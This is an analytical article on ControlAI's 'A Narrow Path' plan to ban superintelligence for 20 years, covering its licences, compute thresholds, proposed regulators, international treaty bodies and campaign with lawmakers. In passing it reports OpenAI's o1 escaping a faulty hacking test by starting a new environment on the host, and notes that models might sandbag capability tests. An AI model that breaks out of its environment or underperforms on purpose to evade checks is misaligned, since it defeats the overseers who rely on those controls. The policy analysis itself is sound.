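# Dave Kasten and ControlAI's "A Narrow Path" plan to prohibit superintelligence

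## Who Dave Kasten is and how the plan came about

*A Narrow Path* is a policy plan for preventing anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport wrote it, and ControlAI, a non-profit campaign group, published it on 2 October 2024. Under the plan, governments would prohibit superintelligence for 20 years, create international bodies that can keep the prohibition in place, and use the time to learn how to make advanced AI that people can control. ControlAI has since taken the plan's national measures to legislators in several countries. In September 2026 a British MP introduced a bill that the group had drafted.

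### Kasten and his co-authors

Kasten is head of policy at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the hacking abilities of AI systems and whether people can control the most advanced models. According to Palisade's biography, he came to the field from consulting, where he advised defence, regulatory and national-security agencies while at Booz Allen and McKinsey, and from a corporate strategy job at the video-game company Activision Blizzard. He then helped a British nonprofit develop its AI policy recommendations and proposals. Palisade gives no dates for these jobs and does not name the nonprofit, though ControlAI fits the description.

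*A Narrow Path* is a joint text by four authors, and its ideas are best treated as belonging to all of them. Palisade's biography of Kasten does not mention the plan or say which parts he drafted. Kasten spent years advising regulators, but there is not enough evidence to trace the plan's licensing rules to that work.

Miotti is ControlAI's founder and chief executive (California Insider, *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI*), and Bilge writes for the group's newsletter, sometimes with Miotti. In its impact report for 2025, ControlAI (2026) put its staff at fewer than 15 people.

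### Superintelligence, AGI and compute

People in this debate use the same terms to mean different things, which matters once a term goes into a law. Kasten uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that is as skilled as the best humans at every cognitive task, and faster and cheaper than human labour. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who now runs a research nonprofit, gave a US Senate subcommittee nearly the same description in September 2026, but as a definition of superintelligence (Kokotajlo (2026), *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). ControlAI uses stricter definitions. *The Direct Institutional Plan* defines superintelligent systems as "more intelligent than all of humanity combined", while the group's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, defines them as more powerful than any individual, company or nation. An AI could outdo the best human expert in every field, and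 so meet Kokotajlo's definition, while falling well short of both of ControlAI's.

Compute is easier to measure. Training a modern AI model involves adjusting a very large number of internal values, called weights, to improve its output, and every adjustment takes arithmetic. Engineers count these arithmetic operations in FLOP and measure a computer's speed in FLOP/s, or operations per second. A cluster of chips running at 10^18 FLOP/s for a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, performs 10^24 FLOP.

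Regulators care about that total because models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and because a developer can estimate it before training starts. "A Narrow Path" says that nobody can predict how intelligent an advanced model will be before building it, so its licensing rules use compute thresholds as a measurable proxy for ability. This proxy becomes less reliable over time because better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation.

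### The premise and the question

"A Narrow Path" bases its case more on what people don't know about AI than on any particular account of how an AI would do harm. It argues that nobody knows how to control an entity more intelligent than people. Developers cannot foresee a system's abilities before they train it, and have only limited ways of measuring them afterwards. Companies are nevertheless investing in superintelligence. The plan concludes that if one of them succeeds under these conditions, the result could be human extinction, and that the prudent course is to stop the attempt until the science exists to make it safe.

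*A Narrow Path* assumes that AI poses an extinction risk and asks what response would remove it for at least 20 years. It does not try to persuade readers who reject the danger altogether. The response should also leave the world stable, through coordination between states, because one country forcing a ban on all the others would bring dangers of its own. ControlAI said it wrote the plan because it had found no other that tried to cover the whole problem, and it presented the plan as a best attempt that others should improve on.

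The plan has three phases. Phase 0, Safety, consists of laws and institutions that individual countries would adopt immediately, including bans and licences, to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. Rival states or rogue groups could undermine a national ban by carrying on, so Phase 1, Stability, adds international institutions to keep the controls in place. In Phase 2, Flourishing, researchers would use the time gained to develop a science of intelligence, including reliable ways to measure it, and engineering methods that make AI safe by design. A Narrow Path aims for people to eventually get the benefits of powerful AI, including an end to disease and extreme poverty, from systems they control.

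### A reader's check of the introduction

Soon after publication, a reader on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, checked the introduction's factual claims. The reader judged that about half were attempts to describe the world accurately, backed by reasoning or a reliable source, rather than claims included mainly to sway an audience.

The first claim to fail was that recent history shows people can create AI that rivals humanity. Its footnote cited a *Scientific American* article from March 2023 whose author had given ChatGPT an IQ test. The reader thought the claim was probably true but that this source did not support it. A second claim also failed, because it appealed to "reasonable" estimates without citing any. Two others passed: that AI companies publicly treat superintelligence as a matter of "when" and not "if", and that leading scientists, politicians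 and industry figures acknowledge an extinction risk. The reader had a reservation about the latter, because "A Narrow Path" cites the Gladstone report, an outside study, as evidence that the US government recognises the risk.

One commenter shared the doubts about the two failed claims but pointed out that a missing reference does not prove a writer was indifferent to the truth. Another reply challenged a claim that had passed, the "when, not if" line. "A Narrow Path" had supported it by citing a personal essay by Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, and an OpenAI announcement of research grants. Balwit's essay included a note that it did not reflect Anthropic's views, and both texts were full of hedges such as "I expect" and "could arrive".

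That objection looks right, and it lowers the score. It also matters to the plan's argument, because the urgency of an immediate ban depends partly on how soon companies expect to succeed. But the reader checked only four claims from the introduction, and none of the three phases. The reader also thought the result was fairly standard for advocacy writing, though below the forum's usual level.

### Taking the plan to lawmakers

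In 2025 ControlAI moved from writing the plan to campaigning for it through the Direct Institutional Plan (DIP). The DIP's first step is to design policies against superintelligence and the technologies leading to it. The second is to inform every relevant person in the democratic process, including legislators, civil servants, journalists and civil society, and ask them to take a position. The proposed national policies follow Phase 0 of A Narrow Path. These include a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence, prohibitions on dangerous precursors such as automated AI research and hacking, a requirement that companies show before running an AI that it will not use forbidden capabilities, and a licensing system for advanced AI development. Anyone can carry out the DIP independently, in any country.

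The group chose such a plain method partly because it objects to how other AI safety groups work. ControlAI's *Designing the DIP* criticises organisations that test AI models for dangerous behaviour, such as METR, mainly for plans that stop too early. Even a perfect test, it argues, would only produce a warning that companies could ignore. The group also faults Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, for trying to place trusted people in influential posts at companies and in government. ControlAI argues that such posts are few and that the approach leaves the public out of the decision.

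Some of the first criticism also applies to the DIP. A lawmaker who takes a stance has not passed a law, and most cannot pass one without their government's help. ControlAI's impact report partly addresses this by describing a coalition of countries that take superintelligence at least as seriously as nuclear war and enforce a prohibition through inspections, sanctions and shared monitoring. The least developed part of the strategy is still how support from backbenchers would lead a government to join that coalition.

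The campaign's outreach has grown quickly. A UK pilot won the support of more than 20 parliamentarians in under three months, more than one in three of those briefed. By March 2026 the group had briefed 279 lawmakers, and about half of those it met in the UK went on to support its campaign. According to its home page, it has now briefed more than 400 lawmakers across the US, UK, Canada and Germany since November 2024, and has more than 125 supporters in the UK and more than 30 in Canada.

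The Canadian figure is already out of date. Samuel Buteau, who leads ControlAI's work in Canada, gave newer numbers in late November under the forum name Ishual. He reported personally briefing over 135 Canadian lawmakers and said there were over 40 public supporters in the federal parliament, about a tenth of its members (Ishual, 2026, *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*). In the US, ControlAI counts more than 100 "members of Congress and staff", so the number of elected members is smaller.

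The conversion rates cover only lawmakers who accepted a meeting, and they were presumably more open to the subject than those who ignored the invitation. Of the 125 British supporters in early May 2026, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between Commons and Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Roughly 46 of the 650 members of the House of Commons were therefore supporters. Personal briefings seem to account for most of the British support. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an assessment that drew partly on the group's own data, attributes only five to ten signatures to the more than 10,000 emails sent by British subscribers.

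### What the supporters have signed

None of these numbers measures support for *A Narrow Path*. British supporters have signed ControlAI's three-paragraph *Campaign Statement*. They agree that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", and they call on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. The statement contains no ban, no 20-year period and no international institutions, so a politician could sign it and still think the plan goes much too far.

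The gap was deliberate. ControlAI explains in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the statement was meant to raise awareness and build a coalition, and that the argument for prohibition came later, once parliamentarians knew the subject better. Supporters' priorities therefore vary. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who has led the campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success would mean guardrails and formal recognition of the threat, but also "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI capabilities.

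Canadian supporters have gone further by signing a version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* that commits them to an international "trust but verify" regime that would prohibit the development of superintelligent AI. This is close to the central aim of the plan's first two phases. Martin Champoux signed on behalf of all the Bloc Québécois MPs, so part of the Canadian support reflects a party's position as well as individual persuasion.

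In September 2026, the British Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligent AI. ControlAI had drafted it with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, and ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents a domestic ban as the first step towards an international agreement. The bill would create criminal offences, restrict precursor technologies and oblige the government to seek a global ban, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The bill defines superintelligence by whether a system could seriously damage national security through its ability to displace, subvert or otherwise defeat the relevant human authorities.

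*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support of the bill. Several of them, including the Labour MP John McDonnell and the former head of the civil service Robin Butler, had also signed the campaign statement. Seventy is a high number compared with the 93 Westminster supporters counted in May, which suggests that many who joined on the milder wording were willing to back an outright ban. But the signatories were not endorsing the whole plan, which includes international bodies that no single parliament could create.

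The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government backing. The bill's second reading, the first full debate on its principles, was scheduled for 13 November. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), published in *Time* later in September, urged governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot".

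## The national bans and licences of Phase 0

Phase 0 contains six policies. ControlAI condensed them for lawmakers in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a short brief for use in any country, proposing four prohibitions, three licences and a regulator to enforce them. There is also an American edition and a British brief, with the same computing threshold for data centres. Kasten submitted nearly the same proposals in March 2025, when the White House science office asked the public for ideas for a national AI plan. He signed the submission, ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), with the title "Policy and operations". It gives the group's position, so it shows that Kasten promoted these rules but not that he devised them.

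### The four prohibitions

The prohibitions apply to models of every size, including those too small to need a licence. The regulator could withdraw an offender's licences, delete its AI systems and pursue criminal charges. Under the full plan, it could also dissolve the company and auction its assets in extreme cases.

ControlAI would first forbid any AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks. This threshold is much lower than the Direct Institutional Plan's definition of superintelligence, and an AGI in Kasten's sense would arguably already exceed it. The brief contains no test for when a system has crossed it. Miotti discussed this difficulty in October 2024 in the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He said developers can roughly predict that ten times more computation will give a more powerful model, but not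 at what point it will match human programmers or begin to persuade people.

The other prohibitions cover more specific dangers, and two of them protect every other limit in the plan. ControlAI would forbid AI systems from improving or developing other AI systems, because systems that can improve themselves or each other can quickly outgrow any restrictions a government has set. It would also ban "environmental breakout", in which a system leaves the environment its developer built for it, because restrictions inside that environment would then no longer work.

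Miotti's example of a breakout came from a faulty hacking test of OpenAI's o1 model in 2024. The model gained access to the virtual machine running the test, started a new environment and solved the challenge there. It never left the server, and Miotti acknowledged that people dispute whether this counts as breaking out. He wanted outside inspectors to settle such disputes, with the burden of proof on the company.

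The breakout rule also covers access that the developer has authorised to outside systems and networks, if the regulator considers the extent of that access unsafe by design. People use AI agents largely because the agents can browse the web, read email and run code. A regulator could use this clause to outlaw much of that market or could leave it alone, and the brief gives little guidance on which to expect.

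The remaining prohibition, "No Unbounded AIs", bars anyone from developing or deploying a system without a safety case, meaning a robust argument that the AI will not use the capabilities of concern. (A drafting slip in the American edition of ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* reverses the rule, permitting only systems for which nobody can make a safety case. Kasten's filing has the correct wording.) Miotti compared the requirement to engineers calculating the load a bridge will bear before anyone drives over it. Developers of narrow systems can already make similar arguments. A model trained only on cancer scans, with no means of running code, will not hack other computers, and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure system, outputs only protein structures.

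General-purpose models are much harder to bound, because developers may still be discovering new abilities a year after training. Miotti thought it possible in principle but said that nobody had done it. He suggested that a developer might guarantee that a model had never seen chemical data and had not worked out chemistry from the rest of its training. Few developers of large models could promise that, since they train on enormous collections of text from every field. How burdensome Phase 0 would be depends largely on how strictly the regulator reads the safety-case rule. A strict reading would have stopped every leading chatbot of 2024, while a company could satisfy a loose one with a few test results and a confident report.

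In June 2025, Apart Research, which organises short research competitions on AI safety, held a "policy sprint" in which entrants looked for weaknesses in the plan. One entrant, Gideon Daniel Giftson T, reviewed all six policies, according to the copy of the entry in Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research*. Giftson found some definitions vague, the rules on AI capabilities technically unsound and the licensing framework inequitable, and thought the plan did not prepare for rare, extreme events. Giftson proposed oversight that begins at chip manufacture and a moratorium on all general AI systems until the tools for analysing them catch up. Giftson thought that even with these measures, nobody could guarantee 20 years without superintelligence.

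This was one entry in a very short event, and its summary gives conclusions without explaining how they were reached. But its main criticism matches Miotti's own account of the science. If nobody can yet show what a general model will not do, a rule that requires this to be shown amounts to a moratorium, and Giftson's proposal has the merit of saying so openly.

### The dispute over "found systems"

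The ban on AIs improving AIs has drawn the most direct criticism. When the group announced *A Narrow Path* on LessWrong, one commenter argued that the ban was not worth including because it would address few dangers that the other rules missed and would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to matter. The commenter preferred a less demanding plan that kept the other three conditions and relied more on reacting to problems as they appeared.

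The authors replied that they had narrowed the ban with a new term, "found systems", which means software produced by mathematical optimization rather than written by people. A language model is a found system because a training program finds its weights, but the training program is not, because engineers write it. The authors said the ban therefore applies to a very small subset of AI activities and leaves most harmless software alone. The critic answered that the definition covers ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system, which makes the ban "still fairly onerous".

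Both descriptions are accurate, because the authors were counting activities and the critic was counting systems. Nearly every modern AI product is a found system, but the ban does not stop people from using one to draft a letter or diagnose a tumour. It applies when a found system helps to build another. Miotti gave the Future of Life Institute Podcast some examples of where the line would fall:

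| Activity | Treatment under the ban |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 considerably helps to develop GPT-5 | Forbidden |
| An engineer at an AI company uses a model to write code for its next model | Unclear, and more dangerous the more the engineer delegates |
| A chip company uses AI to design chips | Allowed |
| An AI transcribes and reviews a meeting about AI development | Allowed |
| People improve an AI themselves | Allowed |

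Companies would have to adopt protocols against full self-improvement and teach their staff about the danger, and courts would decide the borderline cases. But the unclear row describes ordinary work at AI companies. Miotti noted in 2024 that Anthropic and OpenAI already used their models to speed up their engineers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* has since said that AI research is, in an important sense, already being automated, mostly behind closed doors and with no single event marking the start. This strengthens both the critic's point about cost and the authors' point about danger, because the process the plan was meant to prevent is under way.

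That gradual start also makes the ban hard to enforce. An inspector can count chips, but would need access to a company's internal records to learn whether a better training method came from a person or a model. The brief does not explain how the regulator would find out.

A conditional rule might be less burdensome. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes "pacing", under which the government would specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company passed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move computing power and staff elsewhere, for example into new applications of existing models. This resembles the reactive approach the LessWrong critic wanted. But it depends on someone noticing in time that a company has passed a threshold, which is difficult for the same reason the ban is difficult to enforce. If self-improvement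 accelerates as quickly as ControlAI fears, there would also be little time to respond.

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Peter Salib (2026) doubts that self-improvement is as likely as most people in the field assume. He applies the familiar arguments for human fear of advanced AI to the AI itself. A system able to build a more capable successor would have reason to fear it, just as people do. Salib concludes that regulators should put more effort into other risks. His argument applies mainly to an AI that decides for itself whether to build a successor. ControlAI's ban targets at least as much the companies that order their models to build one, and a model's reluctance would protect people only if the model refused those orders.

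### The three licences

Under ControlAI's plan, a company would have to comply with the bans and also obtain a training licence before training any model with more than 10^25 FLOP. It would have to submit a detailed plan for reducing risks, including procedures for shutting down a system that proved unacceptably dangerous. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a draft treaty, from another group opposed to superintelligence, that would ban training outright above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of ControlAI's licensing threshold.

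Cloud providers and data centres with a capacity above 10^17 FLOP/s would need a compute licence. Holders would have to track their hardware and run "know your customer" checks like those at banks, so that nobody could rent large amounts of computing power anonymously. The threshold is low by industry standards, since about a hundred Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, reach it at the numerical precision usual in training.

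An application licence would cover developers who build on a model that already has a licence. Approval would be automatic unless they significantly increased the model's capabilities. In the American version, applicants would also have to declare their product's purpose and economic sector. Kasten explains in his filing that some leaders in Congress preferred to regulate AI sector by sector. Without the declaration, a company could get a general-purpose model approved for one narrow use and then sell it for others.

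The application licence also partly answers a common criticism of compute thresholds. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that AI systems' abilities increasingly come from the software around a model and the computing power used to run it, so rules based on training compute may quickly go out of date. Under ControlAI's scheme, a developer who wrapped a licensed model in software that made it much more capable would need new approval. But if the original model fell below the training threshold, there would be no licence to extend, and only the four prohibitions would apply.

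### How long a threshold lasts

The compute licence is meant to slow down cheating. Suppose an operator secretly trains a model in a data centre that runs at 10^17 FLOP/s, the largest size that needs no licence. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would take 10^25 ÷ 10^17 = 10^8 seconds, or about 3.2 years, even with every chip running at full speed throughout. Inspectors would have that long to discover the project. Miotti compared this delay to the "breakout time" in nuclear arms control, the time a state would need to produce the material for a bomb if it abandoned its commitments.

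Ten such data centres working together could finish in under four months if coordination caused no delay. Miotti pointed out that it would cause some, because chips must exchange information constantly during training and the internet does this less well than the connections inside one building. A licensed site has a much shorter breakout time. At 10^20 FLOP/s, it could perform 10^25 FLOP in about 28 hours, so the safeguard there is tracking and customer checks rather than delay. Miotti said the plan also limits the total computing power of any one data centre, which would preserve some delay even at the largest sites, but the brief contains no such cap.

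Better algorithms shorten all these times. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every *h* years, then after *t* years a developer needs 10^25 × 2^(−*t*/*h*) FLOP to match a model that needed 10^25 at the start. The table shows how the 3.2-year delay would shrink at two assumed rates, which are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Years after the threshold takes effect | Delay if the requirement halves every two years | Delay if it halves every year |
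|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 years | 3.2 years |
| 4 | 9.5 months | 10 weeks |
| 10 | 5 weeks | 27 hours |
| 20 | 27 hours | 95 seconds |

Even at the slower rate, little of the protection would survive the 20 years that the plan is supposed to last.

ControlAI answers that the regulator could change the numbers, since an AI Safety Board would define the thresholds. *Keep the Future Human*, a separate plan by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, says more explicitly that its international agency could lower the computation limit to compensate for better algorithms. This would work for some years, but to restore the 3.2-year delay after 20 years at the slower rate, the board would have to cut the data-centre threshold about a thousandfold, to 10^14 FLOP/s. A single H100 is roughly ten times faster than that. A licence designed for data centres would then apply to anyone who owned one such chip, and the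 inspections would be far more intrusive than anything ControlAI has proposed.

The ban on AIs improving AIs should help slow algorithmic progress, which would make the outcome better, but people would still be free to look for better methods. Another commenter on *A Narrow Path* called this the plan's main weakness, because governments cannot easily stop algorithmic progress by monitoring large data centres.

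Miotti accepted that compute is only a proxy. He told the Future of Life Institute Podcast that balancing model size and training data more efficiently, in line with the Chinchilla scaling laws, had produced large gains with no extra computation. Models that spend longer working on each answer also challenged the thresholds, though he did not think they made them unworkable. The plan's licensing system therefore includes a second trigger. Testers would give AI systems the same tasks as human remote workers, and a system that did better than the humans would count as having crossed a compute threshold, however little computation went into it.

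This is the best reply to the algorithmic objection because it measures ability directly. However, testers can apply it only after a model exists, whereas the training licence applies before. A model might also underperform on purpose (sandbagging). The reviewer of Giftson's entry in the Apart sprint listed this among the problems the entry had identified. The two triggers together are harder to evade than either alone, but neither would reliably stop a developer who builds a dangerously capable model with little computation and does not report it.

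### The regulator and the shutdown switch

ControlAI would give these powers to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries have set up since 2023 to study advanced models, and would make the institutes independent regulators. A Scientific Advisory Group would advise the AI Safety Board, which could order the shutdown of a model or application.

Kasten's filing adapts this design to American practice. Several commissioners with staggered terms would run the agency, as at the Securities and Exchange Commission. The president would nominate them, subject to Senate confirmation, and choose the chairman. Neither party could hold more than half the seats plus one. Fees from AI companies could fund the agency, as drug companies' fees help fund the Food and Drug Administration. ControlAI argued that fees would align incentives and ensure prompt decisions. The fees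 would also make the agency partly dependent on the companies it regulates, a drawback the filing does not discuss.

The filing recommends moving the institute out of the Department of Commerce, but allows for policymakers keeping it there or moving it to Energy or Homeland Security. It rules out the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, because legal limits on their dealings with Americans would make it hard for them to work with American AI companies.

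In an emergency, the plan relies on the developer or the cloud provider to carry out a shutdown order. A commenter on *A Narrow Path* worried that either would hesitate, because switching off a major model is expensive and painful for the company. The commenter suggested letting the regulator shut models down itself and letting companies sue for damages if it acted needlessly. The commenter then noticed that the plan also calls for controls built into chips, and took the reliance on companies to be a temporary measure until those controls were widespread.

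Built-in controls could make a shutdown automatic. In one design from *Keep the Future Human*, a chip can do only a small amount of training or other work before it needs a new authorisation. The authority turns a model off by no longer sending authorisations. Miotti reported in 2024 that researchers were prototyping chips that could check whether a training run had a valid licence.

This would remove the company's hesitation, but it would also let a single authority switch off every system that depended on those chips. A hacker or an authoritarian government might want that power for other reasons, and a technical fault at the authority could interrupt hospitals, power companies and every other user. The commenter's right to sue would deter careless use by a lawful regulator but would not help in the other cases. Until the chips exist, a sensible compromise would be for the regulator to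 decide on shutdowns and for companies to rehearse them, with penalties for delay.

### Two bills in Congress

By December 2026 members of Congress had proposed rules that overlap with these licences, though the overlap is not evidence that ControlAI influenced them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three major proposals, none of them law as of 4 December. Each would create a regulator inside the Department of Commerce and let the government block dangerous models.

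Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. ControlAI's training licence would be required before the company trains the model. The difference matters most for automated AI research, because a company can use a model internally for months without releasing it.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would have a much better chance of seeing how a company uses its own models than a regulator relying on hardware tracking and customer checks would. The draft would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, whereas ControlAI wants a fixed ceiling on what anyone may build.

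Under the same draft, developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Miotti saw a strong case for liability but did not think incentives alone were enough. He argued that everyone already has a reason to avoid extinction, and companies are building the technology anyway. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

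## The international bodies of Phases 1 and 2

A country could adopt every measure in Phase 0 and still face a superintelligence built somewhere else. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute Podcast that competition would also weaken national bans, because a government that sees foreign companies pressing ahead starts to wonder why it is restraining its own and relaxes the rules. Discovering how to control superintelligence would not remove this pressure, because the company that found the method could not make its competitors use it.

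Miotti also argued that without an agreement one country would eventually have to force the others to stop, and some of the others have nuclear weapons. He did not believe any state could take over the rest without a war. "A Narrow Path" therefore calls for a treaty that includes rivals, however hard it is to negotiate.

The treaty would limit the spread of the most dangerous systems, since every additional government or group that has one could cause a disaster. Developers could no longer publish the weights of models above some level of danger for anyone to download. Miotti sympathised with people who fear global surveillance, but he thought proliferation would bring more of it. If anyone could run a dangerous model at home, governments could stay safe only by watching every home. This argument is strongest while dangerous systems need large data centres, and weakens as better algorithms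 reduce the computation they require.

### The commission and GUARD

Miotti described two new bodies. One, the International AI Safety Commission, would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The commission would track the world's AI chips, check that each member had a licensing system and enforced the Phase 0 prohibitions, and help members monitor one another. Members would impose sanctions on countries that broke the rules and on groups that tried to get around them. Miotti did not specify the sanctions in the interview.

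Miotti thought inspections could begin with existing methods. Large data centres use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide, and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips or the machines that print them. Later, the licence-checking chips that researchers were prototyping could also report how much computation a training run was using. He said this would let inspectors see far more than they can of nuclear programmes. He did not want governments to wait for such chips, because he thought the main obstacle was the political decision to start.

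Miotti himself noted that the nuclear comparison is limited because an AI agent, unlike a warhead, can act on its own and work against the people controlling it. The commission's job is also harder than controlling uranium, because a better algorithm can make the same quantity of chips more dangerous, and uranium has no equivalent.

The second body, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD), would be a joint laboratory like CERN, the European centre for particle physics. Its researchers could do more advanced work than private companies, under security as strict as a national-security site's. Once GUARD had shown that a system was safe, it would share the benefits with signatory countries. It might give some systems only to member governments. Miotti's example was a successor to AlphaFold that covered most of chemistry and biology. Such a system would never rebel, but a terrorist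 could use it to design a pathogen.

GUARD would give states an alternative to racing and prevent any one of them from keeping the wealth of an automated economy to itself. But it would also concentrate the riskiest research in one place. An earlier draft treaty that Miotti co-wrote drew an objection on this point. The policy paper behind it had suggested exempting a "Multinational AGI Consortium" from a worldwide limit on computing power. A commenter on *International treaty for global compute caps* called this a very bad idea, arguing that the limit exists only because nobody knows how to build AGI safely, and that an international organisation doesn't know either.

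The authors can reply that GUARD would build controllable AI and stay below superintelligence. But its researchers would need to know when they were getting close, and the authors say nobody can yet measure this. The objection therefore seems right for GUARD's early years. A ceiling on its experiments would help, at least until Phase 2 had produced better measurements.

### What Phase 2 would have to discover

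Phase 2 starts from the observation that AI developers cannot measure intelligence the way a thermometer measures temperature. They can show that one model scores two points more than another on a test, but not how intelligent either is compared with a person or a mouse. Miotti wanted economists and computer scientists to compare AI with people on real work, for example by finding out what share of a salesperson's job a model can do. He hoped that a general theory would develop from these measurements, as thermodynamics developed from crude comparisons of hot and cold. A regulator could then identify the level at which AI might overpower people and set the legal limit well below it.

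"A Narrow Path" calls a system "safe by design" if its developers specify what it may and may not do, and then demonstrate that it complies. Programmers already do this for some military helicopters and nuclear facilities, using formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about how software behaves. Miotti said developers could start with the most important parts of an advanced AI and rely on stated assumptions, such as a fixed amount of computing power and no internet access. He did not expect them to prove everything about it. AI systems have since become much better at producing computer-checked proofs, so this should now be easier. Deciding exactly what to prove is still difficult, because "does not harm anyone" is not a mathematical statement.

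The podcast's host, Gus Docker, doubted that the science would come first. Engineers built steam engines long before physicists could explain them, and improved them after failures. Miotti replied that people can learn from an exploding factory but might not survive a failed superintelligence. The makers of the atomic bomb had a theory that let them calculate whether it would ignite the atmosphere. This is a good reason to want a theory of intelligence, but it does not show that 20 years is long enough to find one. Miotti chose 20 years partly to make the authors check whether their measures would hold for a definite period, and he acknowledged that people experienced in building institutions often think it is too short.

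### Why states might join

If "A Narrow Path" is right about the danger, a state gains nothing by winning the race, because an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill the winner's citizens too. Governments would not have to trust or like each other to act on this. The United States and the Soviet Union limited nuclear weapons while each was preparing for war with the other. GUARD would give smaller countries a further reason to join. Docker asked why Nigeria, for example, should sign if its economy might grow faster outside the treaty, and Miotti answered that members would share the laboratory's discoveries as well as the protection.

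Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues used game theory in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) to ask when selfish states would choose a moratorium. In their model, two states each decide once whether to race or pause. One may have a lead, which raises its chance of winning. Racing makes a state faster, but if it wins, there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control of the technology, a figure the researchers based on surveys of AI experts. Pausing removes the risk.

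A state that wins safely receives 1, and its rival receives 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If *W* is 1, the loser gets nothing. If either state loses control, both suffer damage *C*, which can be much larger than 1. The variable *σ* represents uncertainty about the technology, and a higher value makes a lead less decisive.

Let *s* be the chance that a racing winner keeps control (0.85), let *q* be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, and let *B* = (1 − *s*)/*σ*. A state whose rival pauses should also pause if

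*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *q* − 1.

If the rival races, a state should pause only if

*C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × (e^*B* − 1) × *q* − 1.

The second threshold is higher because a state that pauses alone is likely to lose. The table applies the formulas to two equally capable states, using the three combinations of *W* and *σ* that Roussel and colleagues plotted.

| Conditions | Both race if *C* is below | Both pause if *C* is above |
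|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (*W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (*W* = 1, *σ* = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller prize, low uncertainty (*W* = 0.7, *σ* = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two figures, each state will pause if it expects the other to pause and race if it expects the other to race. Inspections would matter most in this range, because they give each state a reason to believe the other will pause.

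Suppose the winner takes all, uncertainty is low, and one state has a lead that would let it win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice. When the cost of disaster, *C*, is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the weaker state races to catch up. Above 3.6, both pause. The two can therefore reach a stable moratorium at a much lower cost of disaster than equals who do not trust each other.

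Anyone who accepts the premise of *A Narrow Path* would surely consider extinction more than nine times as bad as winning is good, so on this model even a completely selfish government should stop. The main question is whether governments believe the premise. GUARD could also help with those that are less worried, because sharing its benefits would reduce *W*, the value of winning, so pausing would make sense even for governments that consider extinction less bad.

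The model makes a moratorium look more attractive than it would be in practice. It assumes that if both states pause, one of them still wins safely and neither loses anything from the delay. Those assumptions fit a very careful race better than a 20-year prohibition under which nobody obtains superintelligence. A president who wanted results before the next election would also value the pause less than the model assumes. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that domestic politics could overturn their result, that more than two competitors would probably make pausing harder, and that states may be unable to verify an agreement even when it is in their interest.

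They also argue that governments are taking the danger more seriously, citing opinion polls, the international AI summits and the October 2023 US executive order on AI safety. But President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and the researchers say that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited. Two of the seven are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, but readers can check the algebra for themselves.

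### Why they might race or cheat

Many people in the field, including Kasten in his own forecast, expect states to race. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute cited the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a superintelligence plan backed by more than $53 billion. The announcement came in September 2025, a month before a widely signed public call for a ban.

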